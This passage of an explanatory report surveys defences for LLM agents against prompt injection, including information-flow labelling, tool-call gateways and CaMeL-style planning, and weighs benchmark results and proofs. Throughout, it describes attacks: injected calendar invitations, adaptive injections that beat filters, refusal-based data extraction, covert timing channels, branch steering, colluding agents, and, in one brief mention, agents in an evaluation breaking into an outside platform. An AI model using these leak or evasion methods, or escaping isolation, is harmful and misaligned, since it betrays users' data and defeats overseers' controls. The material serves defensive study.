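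CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem. Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. The software that runs the program attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and can refuse an address that came from a stranger's invitation. A practical drawback is that the model has to write the program before it sees any tool's output, so somebody has to document the format of that output in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out.

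### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which either allows or blocks an agent's use of a tool. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before each action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft called FIDES that works this way. In its simplest form, every piece of data has one label for integrity, either *trusted* or *untrusted*, and one for confidentiality, either *public* or *secret*. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

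(trusted, secret) + (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A more detailed version replaces the labels *public* and *secret* with a list of people who may read the data. If an output combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

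The software can check two rules before a tool call. The integrity rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it.

The simplest agent of this type has one label for everything its model has read. In the calendar example, the label starts as (trusted, public). It becomes (untrusted, secret) when the model reads the calendar, because strangers can write to the calendar and its contents are private. The integrity rule then blocks every email, which stops the attack but also stops the email the user asked for.

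FIDES avoids this by using the dual LLM idea selectively. If a tool returns data that would make the model's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The label of the planning model's input then stays the same throughout the task:

| Step | Label of the planning model's input | Label of the data handled |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
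| FIDES stores the calendar in a variable | Trusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
| The quarantined model writes the schedule into another variable | Trusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
| The planning model proposes the email | Trusted, public | Recipient trusted; body untrusted and secret |

A designer can require that the decision to send an email and the recipient's address come from trusted data, while allowing the body to be untrusted. Under this rule, John gets his email. If the address had come from the hostile invitation, it would have been labeled *untrusted* and the check would have failed.

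If the calendar's label lists only the user as a reader, the confidentiality rule blocks the email to John too. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a policy that lets data leave if either rule is satisfied. The user's own request can then release private data to anyone, but an agent under a stranger's influence can send the data only to people who were already allowed to read it.

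Some requests require the planning model to learn something from untrusted data. For "If I have a meeting after five, tell John I'll be late", it has to know whether there is such a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. Hostile text could make the answer wrong, so that John gets a false warning, but it couldn't give the planning model a new instruction. With *k* yes-or-no answers, the planning model can be led to at most 2*ᵏ* different courses of action, a limit that free text doesn't have. For three answers, a designer could check all 8 in advance.

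FIDES treats the model as trusted until it reads something untrusted, which is a weaker precaution than the one in *APPA*. A model with a hidden backdoor might misbehave while it is still labeled *trusted*. Kim and colleagues suggest enforcing the confidentiality rule even then, though this would interrupt the user more often. FIDES also depends on correct labels, and information can still leak through the order in which an agent calls its tools.

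### Tests on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from the benchmark AgentDojo. Its 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages, fall into four settings: office, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used also had 36 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker. Researchers place the attacker's text in data that the agent will read, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

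Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the AgentDojo attack that had worked best against that model. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES's variables but no checks before tool calls, 21 succeeded, and with the checks on, none did. Three attacks still counted as successes under AgentDojo's own scoring, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that none violated the policy.

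The zero is weaker evidence about unknown attacks than it first appears. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. The wording of an attack made no difference, but they knew which fields the attacks would use, so the test can't show what would happen if an attacker used a field everyone had considered safe. A designer who applied default deny to the labels would mark every field as untrusted until they had a reason to trust it, which would probably block more legitimate tasks.

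### Tests that give the attacker control of the model

A more direct test of the argument is to assume that the persuasion has already worked. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) did this with a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from outside the model. The gateway records what the agent has done in a session and blocks certain combinations of actions. An agent might be allowed to read private files and to send external email, but not to do one after the other. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent's permissions can be narrower than the first's but not wider.

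Muruaga used 609 pairings of a user task with an attack from AgentDojo. In each one, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the attacker had taken complete control of the model.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
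| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event, and the gateway doesn't examine an action's details. The other four succeeded because no rule forbade reading a file and then deleting one.

Those four show a weakness in the approach. The forbidden combinations are a block list, so unlike default deny, they depend on the designer anticipating each dangerous one. Muruaga measured this on another benchmark, InjecAgent. None of its 544 data-theft attacks succeeded against the full set of rules, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed one rule.

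The simulation is also simpler than a real takeover, because the inserted calls are scripted and don't change when the gateway blocks them. Muruaga designed the separate adaptive attacks, and no outside team has tried to break the gateway.

Kim and colleagues gave the attacker even more control. Their system, FLOWSH, extends information-flow control to the shell, the command line on which an agent can run almost any program. Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so FLOWSH watches which files each command reads and which websites it contacts. It checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them.

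In the test, the attacker dictated everything the model wrote once hostile text reached it. FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks run against it, while all 51 attacks run in a permissive sandbox succeeded. The attacks came from only 19 scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves. But better wording could not have improved the attacker's chances in those scenarios, because the attacker already had complete control of the model. Only a bug, a wrong label or a badly chosen policy could have let an attack through.

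### Progent and the question of who writes the rules

The defences that failed against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* mostly relied on recognising attacks or training the model to resist them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, an external check, would fail too. They used three of AgentDojo's four settings and ran each test three times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was the agent and also wrote Progent's rules.

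| | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. It presented the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved, to try to get the model to add it to the list of allowed actions. This didn't work, and the attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

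This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The researchers tried one handwritten attack template on one small model, and in the office setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

A larger test had similar results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly, guided only by whether each one worked. Five defences had almost completely stopped the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, a purpose-built filter, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

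A more serious problem is that the rules themselves can allow what the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues ran several designs on 15 open models, most of them small, and had each model write its own rules. Progent's software enforced the rules correctly, but on 14 of the 15 models some of the rules let attacks through. In total, 676 of 13,935 attacks (4.9%) succeeded, compared with 16.7% without a defence. When Muruaga tested Progent with rules that people had written, no attacks succeeded.

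A model that writes the rules is part of the trusted base, even if it never makes the final decision. A new attack that misleads this model can defeat a monitor that enforces the rules perfectly.

CapLite avoids the problem by not letting the model write any rules. Before it reads untrusted data, the model has to commit to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount or web address appears in the user's request. In the calendar example, the user gave John's name but not his email address, so CapLite would stop and ask for confirmation. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it.

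CaMeL allowed only 20 successful attacks, 17 of them on a single model. The model writes a program, but CaMeL's developers write the policies that check it. When the model wrote the program badly, it usually wouldn't run.

### What the restrictions cost

All of these designs make agents less useful. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed with and without each design, when nobody was available to approve blocked actions. The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the designs.

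| Design | Model | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of four settings | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL | OpenAI o3 | AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | 15 open models | AgentDojo | 59% | 25% |
| CapLite | 15 open models | AgentDojo | 59% | 28% |
| Muruaga's gateway | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 70% |
| FLOWSH | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 office and research tasks | 94% | 59% |
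| FLOWSH | GPT-6.2 Sol | 89 command-line tasks | 78% | 62% |

Part of the performance loss comes from models that handle the design badly, and this part should shrink as models improve. CaMeL lost 7 percentage points with o3, a strong model for its time, but 34 with the open models. With one open model, 68% of the programs wouldn't run. FIDES also did better when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. In the travel setting, its task completion rate rose from 41% to 68%.

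The rest of the drop in completed tasks comes from the restrictions themselves. With no one to approve exceptions, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs of the office and research tasks that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. A better model would not help much with those 27, because the software can't distinguish them from data theft, in which the agent also reads a stranger's text, reads something private and then tries to contact the outside world.

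A person can approve the exceptions. With an approver available, FLOWSH completed 88% of the office and research tasks and asked for approval about once per completed task. A system that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee would have needed nearly seven requests. However, the approver in this test was a program that never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93% of requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people make better decisions when FLOWSH asks less often and explains more.

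Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences relied on current language models. They recommended building agents for specific applications, where a designer knows which actions the task requires. FLOWSH is a partial exception, since a shell is about as general as a tool can be. But its guarantee covers only the data flows its policy describes, and it blocked most tasks that combined strangers' text with private data, which people might well want a general assistant to do.

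The difficulty is greatest when the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often if the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message or document said. Each of these designs needs an independent statement of what the user wants, so that the software can check the agent's actions against it. If the user tells the assistant, "Do whatever today's calendar entries ask", the attacker's invitation is one of those entries, and the software has no basis for treating it differently.

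## What can still get past a well-designed AI system?

An attack can get past a well-designed AI system by breaking an assumption that the design depends on. A check on tool calls prevents leaks only if information can't leave any other way. A rule about who may receive an email works only if the danger lies in the recipient and not in the text. Designers can often name such assumptions in advance, which helps against attacks they can't name, but the assumptions may still be false. Computer scientists described the problem of information leaking through unchecked channels in 1973, and nobody has fully solved it.

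### The confinement problem

Suppose a company works out its taxes with a program written by a stranger. The program needs the company's accounts, and the company wants to be sure that the program won't send them to its author. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave this problem its name. Access controls don't solve it, because the program has to read the accounts to do its job. The owner of an AI agent that handles private mail has the same problem, because text written by a stranger may take over the model.

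Lampson gave examples of how a program might get data out:

- It can leave a file where its author will find it later.
- It can hide data in something it is supposed to send its author, such as the bill for its services.
- It can use a side channel, which Lampson called a covert channel. The program might alternate between heavy computing and reading from disk, while its author's own program on the same machine measures the slowdown.

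In another of his examples, a program uses a safety feature to send a signal. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program that is only allowed to read the file can open and close it in a pattern, and the program's author can detect the pattern by trying to write to the file.

Lampson's remedy for misused bills and covert channels was to let the customer determine everything that goes into them. The two sides agree on the bill beforehand, as with a purchase order, and the operating system slows the program down so that its timing follows a set pattern. If that takes too many resources, the system can limit how much data a channel carries. But these remedies work only for identified channels, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

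The same remedies apply to agents. If a hijacked agent can signal one bit through the speed of each reply, it needs 128 replies to leak a 128-bit key. The software could release every reply after exactly one minute, which would hide the signal but make the agent tedious to use. It could also end each session after 20 replies, which would limit the leak to 20 bits, provided the agent can't continue it in the next session. Lampson assumed that a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next, which isn't true of an agent with long-term memory.

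An agent can also reveal information by declining to act. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes an attacker who asks someone's assistant to clean up a shared page that mixes true and invented facts about a third person. The assistant refuses to delete the true entries, which shows the attacker which ones are true. The attack requires no prompt injection, and the assistant writes nothing private.

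With this and two similar methods, Shim and colleagues extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items from an assistant whose instructions required consent before sharing. Older attacks, which those instructions were written to stop, had extracted 1.9% to 3.0%. The researchers then moved the check outside the assistant's conversation, where software inspects everything the assistant writes or shares, and leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. However, they designed both the new attacks and the defence, and the defence still uses a separate language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record.

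### Timing and the seL4 proofs

The best test of Lampson's doubt is probably seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and decides which program runs). Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C stop programs from passing information to one another except where the configuration allows it. They assumed that all the programs on the machine were malicious and worked together, and that the attacker knew the kernel's code. The proof therefore covers attack programs that nobody has written yet, as long as its assumptions hold.

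The work also uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A program could delete its own reference and learn from the result whether another program still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare reference that no program can delete.

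This partly answers Lampson. A proof that no information leaks has to cover every channel in the mathematical model of the system, including those nobody had noticed. But the proof can't reveal a channel that the model leaves out, and the seL4 model leaves out detailed timing. In the version Murray and colleagues verified, each program had a fixed slice of time. A program could overrun its slice by asking the kernel for something just before time ran out. The next program then started late and could measure the delay.

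The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that its hardware model does not capture every channel and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray proposed extending the proof to timing. Sison (2026) explains in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the kernel would give each program its own part of the larger caches, reset the state inside the processor core whenever it switched programs, and make every switch take the same time. Fixing the switch time is a form of Lampson's remedy, because it removes the program's influence over the signal.

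Progress has been slow. *Time Protection*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that works on seL4, reports that complete protection is impossible on present hardware, so processors will have to change as well. The work stopped when a grant ran out, then resumed in 2025. Sison told a conference in September 2026 that the original plan for the proof had broken the existing proofs in too many places. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others.

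Stone's review of zero-days suggests that timing leaks are a minor risk for most companies for now. But seL4 shows that a team can describe a gap exactly and still be unable to close it thirteen years later.

### Information in what a program does not do

Timing is outside most designs for AI agents too, but some leaks occur inside the part that a design is supposed to track. Information-flow control depends on labels that follow the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found cases in which CaMeL fails to update a label. The simplest is a textbook problem that goes back to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton, and this short program shows the principle:

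```
a = true
b = true
if secret: a = false
if a: b = false
if b: send a message
```

Suppose the secret is true. The third line makes `a` false, and the software labels it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `b` is still true and labeled *public*, and the program sends the message. If the secret is false, `b` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The recipient learns the secret from whether a message arrives, yet the software treats `b` as public in both cases. CaMeL misses this leak because it updates labels only on branches that run, and here skipping a branch reveals the secret.

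A second gap is the code that manages retries, which CaMeL doesn't track. If a program fails, CaMeL has the model write another and tries again. Whether a security rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A single bit rarely matters, but someone who can cause repeated attempts can collect many. Fourteen bits are enough to identify a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values.

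A well-designed system can still have flaws in the logic of its design that the benchmark attacks don't exploit. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules switched on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's own developers had demonstrated two side channels in it, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close such gaps. Every value carries a label, and retries happen inside the tracked program. LLMbda stops the program if a branch that depends on a secret would add to a public conversation with the model. Proof-checking software has verified that secrets can't influence public results, even in programs that the model writes while the agent is running.

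The theorem leaves one exception, which is that a secret may influence whether the program finishes. If the program fails to finish with probability *d*₁ for one value of the secret and *d*₂ for another, then

difference in visible results ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

where the difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities of each result. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, it is at most 0.03. This bound covers one run, so an outside program that restarts the agent again and again could still collect more.

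### Permitted actions with corrupted content

Even when the labels work, an attacker can supply false content for an action the user wants. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with three models and 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

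During the attack, the agent did what the user had asked. Before the model in this system reads any untrusted data, it can mark some of the data it expects as acceptable for a sensitive action, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but so do honest requests of the same type. Using Qwen3.7-plus, one of the models tested, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with endorsement and 30 without it.

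Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of information-flow defences and note that four independently built systems had similar remaining failures. By their own account, CaMeL failed on the same payment task. But they also report that another shared failure came from the benchmark's scoring, which counted a word-for-word quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Still, labels alone seem unlikely to help, because an honest file and a forged one would have the same label.

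The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. One model writes the whole plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if, for example, a cookie notice appears. A second model then looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, such as whether there is a notice and where its button is. Because the plan is already written, hostile text on a web page can't add a step to it.

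But the page can deceive the second model. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice may get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website. Closing cookie notices was in the plan, so the agent never leaves the approved steps. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It works because the agent chooses among the approved steps using information that an attacker can fake.

These plans also contain many more choices than plans for agents that use ordinary tools:

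| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Forty independent yes-or-no answers would allow about a trillion courses of action. The real number is lower, because many branches come up only after a particular earlier choice, but it is still far too large to check by hand.

Rules about actions don't help much with clicks either. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues considered checking the second model's answer against the web page's underlying code, or asking another model to confirm it. They designed an attack to test each check, and they expect any such defence to work only with some probability. They left out CaMeL's own rules about data, so they tested the design at its weakest.

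### Text with the wrong label

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Almost every labelling system treats whatever the user enters as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Simon Willison's warning that if somebody tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text, every later check relies on a false label. Claude Opus 5.5's weakness against pasted instructions is the same problem inside a model, but in a labelling system even a perfect checker would fail.

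Suppose an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat and adds, "Please deal with this." The email contains an attacker's account number. CapLite blocks payments to accounts that don't appear in the user's request, but it would allow a payment to this account because the pasted email is part of the request.

Mistakes in the software can have the same effect. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Default deny would treat that data as untrusted.

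The same principle could apply to pasted text, since an application can usually tell pasting from typing. But people also paste their own notes, addresses and instructions, and the agent would have to ask about all of them. Labelling is even harder when several people have written parts of a message. If an employee forwards a customer's email with a comment on top, the software has to work out which lines each of them wrote.

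### Three difficulties that ordinary software does not have

Designers who know about these gaps may still struggle to write rules that close them. Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons why established security principles are hard to apply to agents.

**The trusted base is probabilistic.** Some processors block every attempt to run code from memory marked as data. A language model that guards a system may block attacks 99% of the time, and an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think a provable defence on such a foundation may be impossible. They recommend correcting the model with reliable outside information. One system they cite, SkillFence, checks a voice assistant's interpretation of speech against the user's browsing history and installed apps.

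The designs that restrict tool calls follow this advice, but a model still writes the rules in Progent and decides which untrusted data to endorse in LLMbda.

**The policy changes with each task.** Suppose a user tells an agent, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where programmers manage projects, and an issue is a page about one problem.) The agent should only be able to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Clearing its memory before the new task would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, somebody has to work out the new permissions while a stranger's text from the page is still in the model's input.

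**It can be unclear where to check an agent's actions.** A phone app has to go through the operating system to use the camera, so the system can check the request. An agent that clicks on things has no equivalent place where its actions have a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate, which checks the messages a browser sends to websites instead of the clicks that cause them. That works well for websites, but Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop programs have no such common layer.

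Christodorescu and colleagues add a fourth difficulty: agents often need to follow instructions they find. An agent learns to use a new tool by reading its documentation, and users who make vague requests expect the agent to pick up details as it works. Blocking every outside instruction would therefore block much of what makes an agent useful. Web browsers face a similar problem, but they can trace code to the website it came from and confine it, while an agent usually can't tell where an instruction originated.

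### Harm that consists of words

All of these rules govern actions, so they don't apply when the harm comes from what the agent writes. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare ten bids for a contract, and one bid contains a hidden instruction to praise it. The agent can only read the bids and write a summary, but the summary recommends the wrong supplier and the manager signs. Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write, and they note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what their system is meant to prevent.

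Lampson distinguished this problem from leaks. When a program doesn't do what its seller promised, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no trace. But the manager asked for a summary to avoid reading the bids, and so may not notice if the summary is wrong.

Least privilege helps even less against a jailbreak of a chatbot that has no tools. If a user gets it to give dangerous instructions, the answer itself is harmful, and the maker can't remove the chatbot's ability to answer without making it useless. The maker has to rely on training and filters instead.

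### What proofs leave out

Murray and colleagues write that the history of computer security is "littered with published security proofs" that new attacks broke. They give three causes: the proof contains an error, its assumptions are unrealistic, or it establishes a weaker property than people thought.

Errors in the reasoning are now the smallest of these concerns, because software can check every step. Wrong assumptions are harder to catch. The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware behaves as described and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Murray and colleagues imagine someone adapting seL4 to a new processor with extra storage locations that the kernel never reads. If the kernel doesn't clear them when it switches programs, one program could leave data there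 for another, and the proof might still succeed.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. An agent has many such meeting points, since each tool connects it to software somebody else wrote. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, because their model of an agent treats every tool and data source as part of the verified program.

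A proof can also be correct and cover less than a reader expects. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or other kinds of error. Similarly, LLMbda's theorem guarantees that secrets won't influence public results, but not that a payment request is genuine.

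A proof with stated assumptions is still useful against unknown attacks. Any attack that breaks the proven property has to violate one of those assumptions, so defenders know where to look. The seL4 project argues that its list of assumptions lets people decide whether to trust the kernel by answering a few specific questions instead of examining thousands of lines of code. But the list can be incomplete. For one part of the proof, about how the kernel uses memory, the project says readers have to trust the team to have found all the necessary conditions.

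### When the agent is the attacker

Most agent designs assume the attacker is an outsider who deceives the model. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's platform, although they were supposed to be isolated. An agent that pursues a goal its owner never gave it can do harm without reading hostile text, so rules that take effect only after the model reads such text may come too late.

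Like FIDES, LLMbda has this weakness when endorsement is on. Endorsement lets an agent pay a bill from a file, but a badly behaved model could bypass the check by endorsing anything before the agent starts reading. If the plan contains no endorsement, Garby and colleagues' guarantee holds even when an attacker fully controls the model, provided that the tools check their inputs and the labels are right.

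Several agents together can also divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless one at a time. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested four defences against misuse by a user, a compromised agent and collusion between agents, and none worked against all three. For seL4, Murray and colleagues assumed from the start that all the programs were conspiring, so they did not have to rely on good behaviour. A designer could assume the same of agents, but would then have to treat every message between them and every shared file as a possible way for them to leak information or signal to each other.

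## Do impossibility proofs settle the question?

Impossibility proofs don't settle the question. They rule out a perfect detector of bad programs, but they don't rule out systems that limit what a bad program or prompt can do. In the best-known proof, from the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt, but a system can restrict what a program does without solving that problem.

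### Why there is no perfect detector

The halting problem is to write a program that can read any other program and report whether it will eventually stop. Running the other program and waiting doesn't work, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop on the next one. Evans explains Turing's argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Suppose such a program exists and is called Halts. A second program, Contrary, runs Halts on its own code and then does the opposite of what Halts reports. If Halts reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts reports that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no program can correctly report whether every other program will stop.

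Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same argument to viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs with copies of themselves. Suppose a detector can always recognise a virus. An attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is then wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is classified as harmless and infects nothing if it is classified as a virus.

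Rice's theorem extends this to almost any program behaviour. If some programs have the behaviour and others don't, no detector can tell the two groups apart in every case. Evans shows this for viruses by taking any program, redirecting its file changes to a temporary copy so that it can't infect anything, and attaching a virus to the end. The combined program infects something only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem.

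These results apply to detectors that must be right about every program. A detector that flags everything never misses a virus, and a more useful one may be right nearly all the time. Cohen noted that a defender can detect any particular virus, but that an attacker who knows the detector can then change the virus to get past it. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could run a program until it stopped or repeated an earlier state. But a machine with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states.)

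A defender can also stop an attack without detecting it. In Evans's proof, the redirected program can't infect a permanent file, whether or not it contains a virus. Evans sees no theoretical reason why defences that alter or interrupt programs can't be perfect. The difficulty is defining bad behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful programs.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gives the extreme example of a system that can only display files. A virus stored there is only text on a screen, because the system cannot change files. Cohen thought this might suit a mail system, but not people who write programs. By his account, viruses spread when users share information, pass on what they receive, and can treat any data as a program. An LLM agent that reads and edits shared documents roughly meets all three conditions, since it may treat any text as an instruction.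 The agent designs that keep strangers' text away from the planning model remove the third condition.

### Whether an access right can leak

There is also an impossibility proof about permissions. Suppose Sam owns a file and is about to let Joe read it. Sam wants to know whether someone he doesn't trust could later gain the right to read it. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represent a permission system as a table of who may do what to which file, plus a list of commands that change the table. They call the system safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell of the table that didn't already contain it.

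"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether an access right will leak to a user who should not have it. The proof shows that a set of permission rules can imitate any computer program. Users in the permissions table stand for cells of the computer's memory, their rights stand for the symbols in those cells, and each command carries out one step. One special right appears only if the program reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict whether that right will leak would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

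Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm does exist for simpler rules, where each command makes only one change, such as adding one right or creating one file. The shortest route to a leak then can't exceed a certain length, so a program can try every route up to that length. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in this part of the proof and reached the same conclusion. An algorithm also exists if nobody can create new users or files, though it may be too slow to use.

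Harrison and colleagues admitted that limiting each command to one change was not very realistic. But according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security can be checked in time proportional to its size.

An agent that can create other agents and choose their permissions might raise the same problem. Muruaga's gateway avoids it by never giving a second agent wider permissions than the first. If the first agent can't send email, none of its helpers can either, however many it creates, and we can see this without searching through sequences of commands. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". It only meant that those researchers had to work on restricted or individual cases, such as the one the seL4 proofs covered decades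 later.

### Vassilev's proof about AI guardrails

A newer proof is about AI itself. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. He counts filters, safety training, limits on tools, and rules that require a person's approval as guardrails. If he is right about all of these, the theorem also covers the restricted agent designs.

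The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random letters usually have no program much shorter than the text itself. Vassilev applies this to prompts that a policy bans:

1. The policy bans infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a banned prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence at the start.
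2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a banned prompt. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many banned prompts.
3. Suppose a checker accepts only valid proofs. Write a search program that goes through the banned prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
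4. The length of the search program is roughly *k* + log₂ *n* bits, where *k* is fixed and log₂ *n* is the space needed to write down *n*. For a large enough *n*, this is less than *n*.
5. If the search program ever outputs a prompt, then a program shorter than *n* bits has output it. The statement about that prompt is false, although the checker accepted a proof of it. This can't happen, so the search never succeeds.

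For example, if *k* is 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the search program is about 10,020 bits long, so it can't output a prompt that requires more than a million bits. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any banned prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

### Does a banned prompt have to get through?

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of a program, and a filter can refuse a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it.

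Suppose a policy bans every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A filter that searches for the word catches every banned prompt, even though there are infinitely many of them and, for most of the long ones, nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs them.

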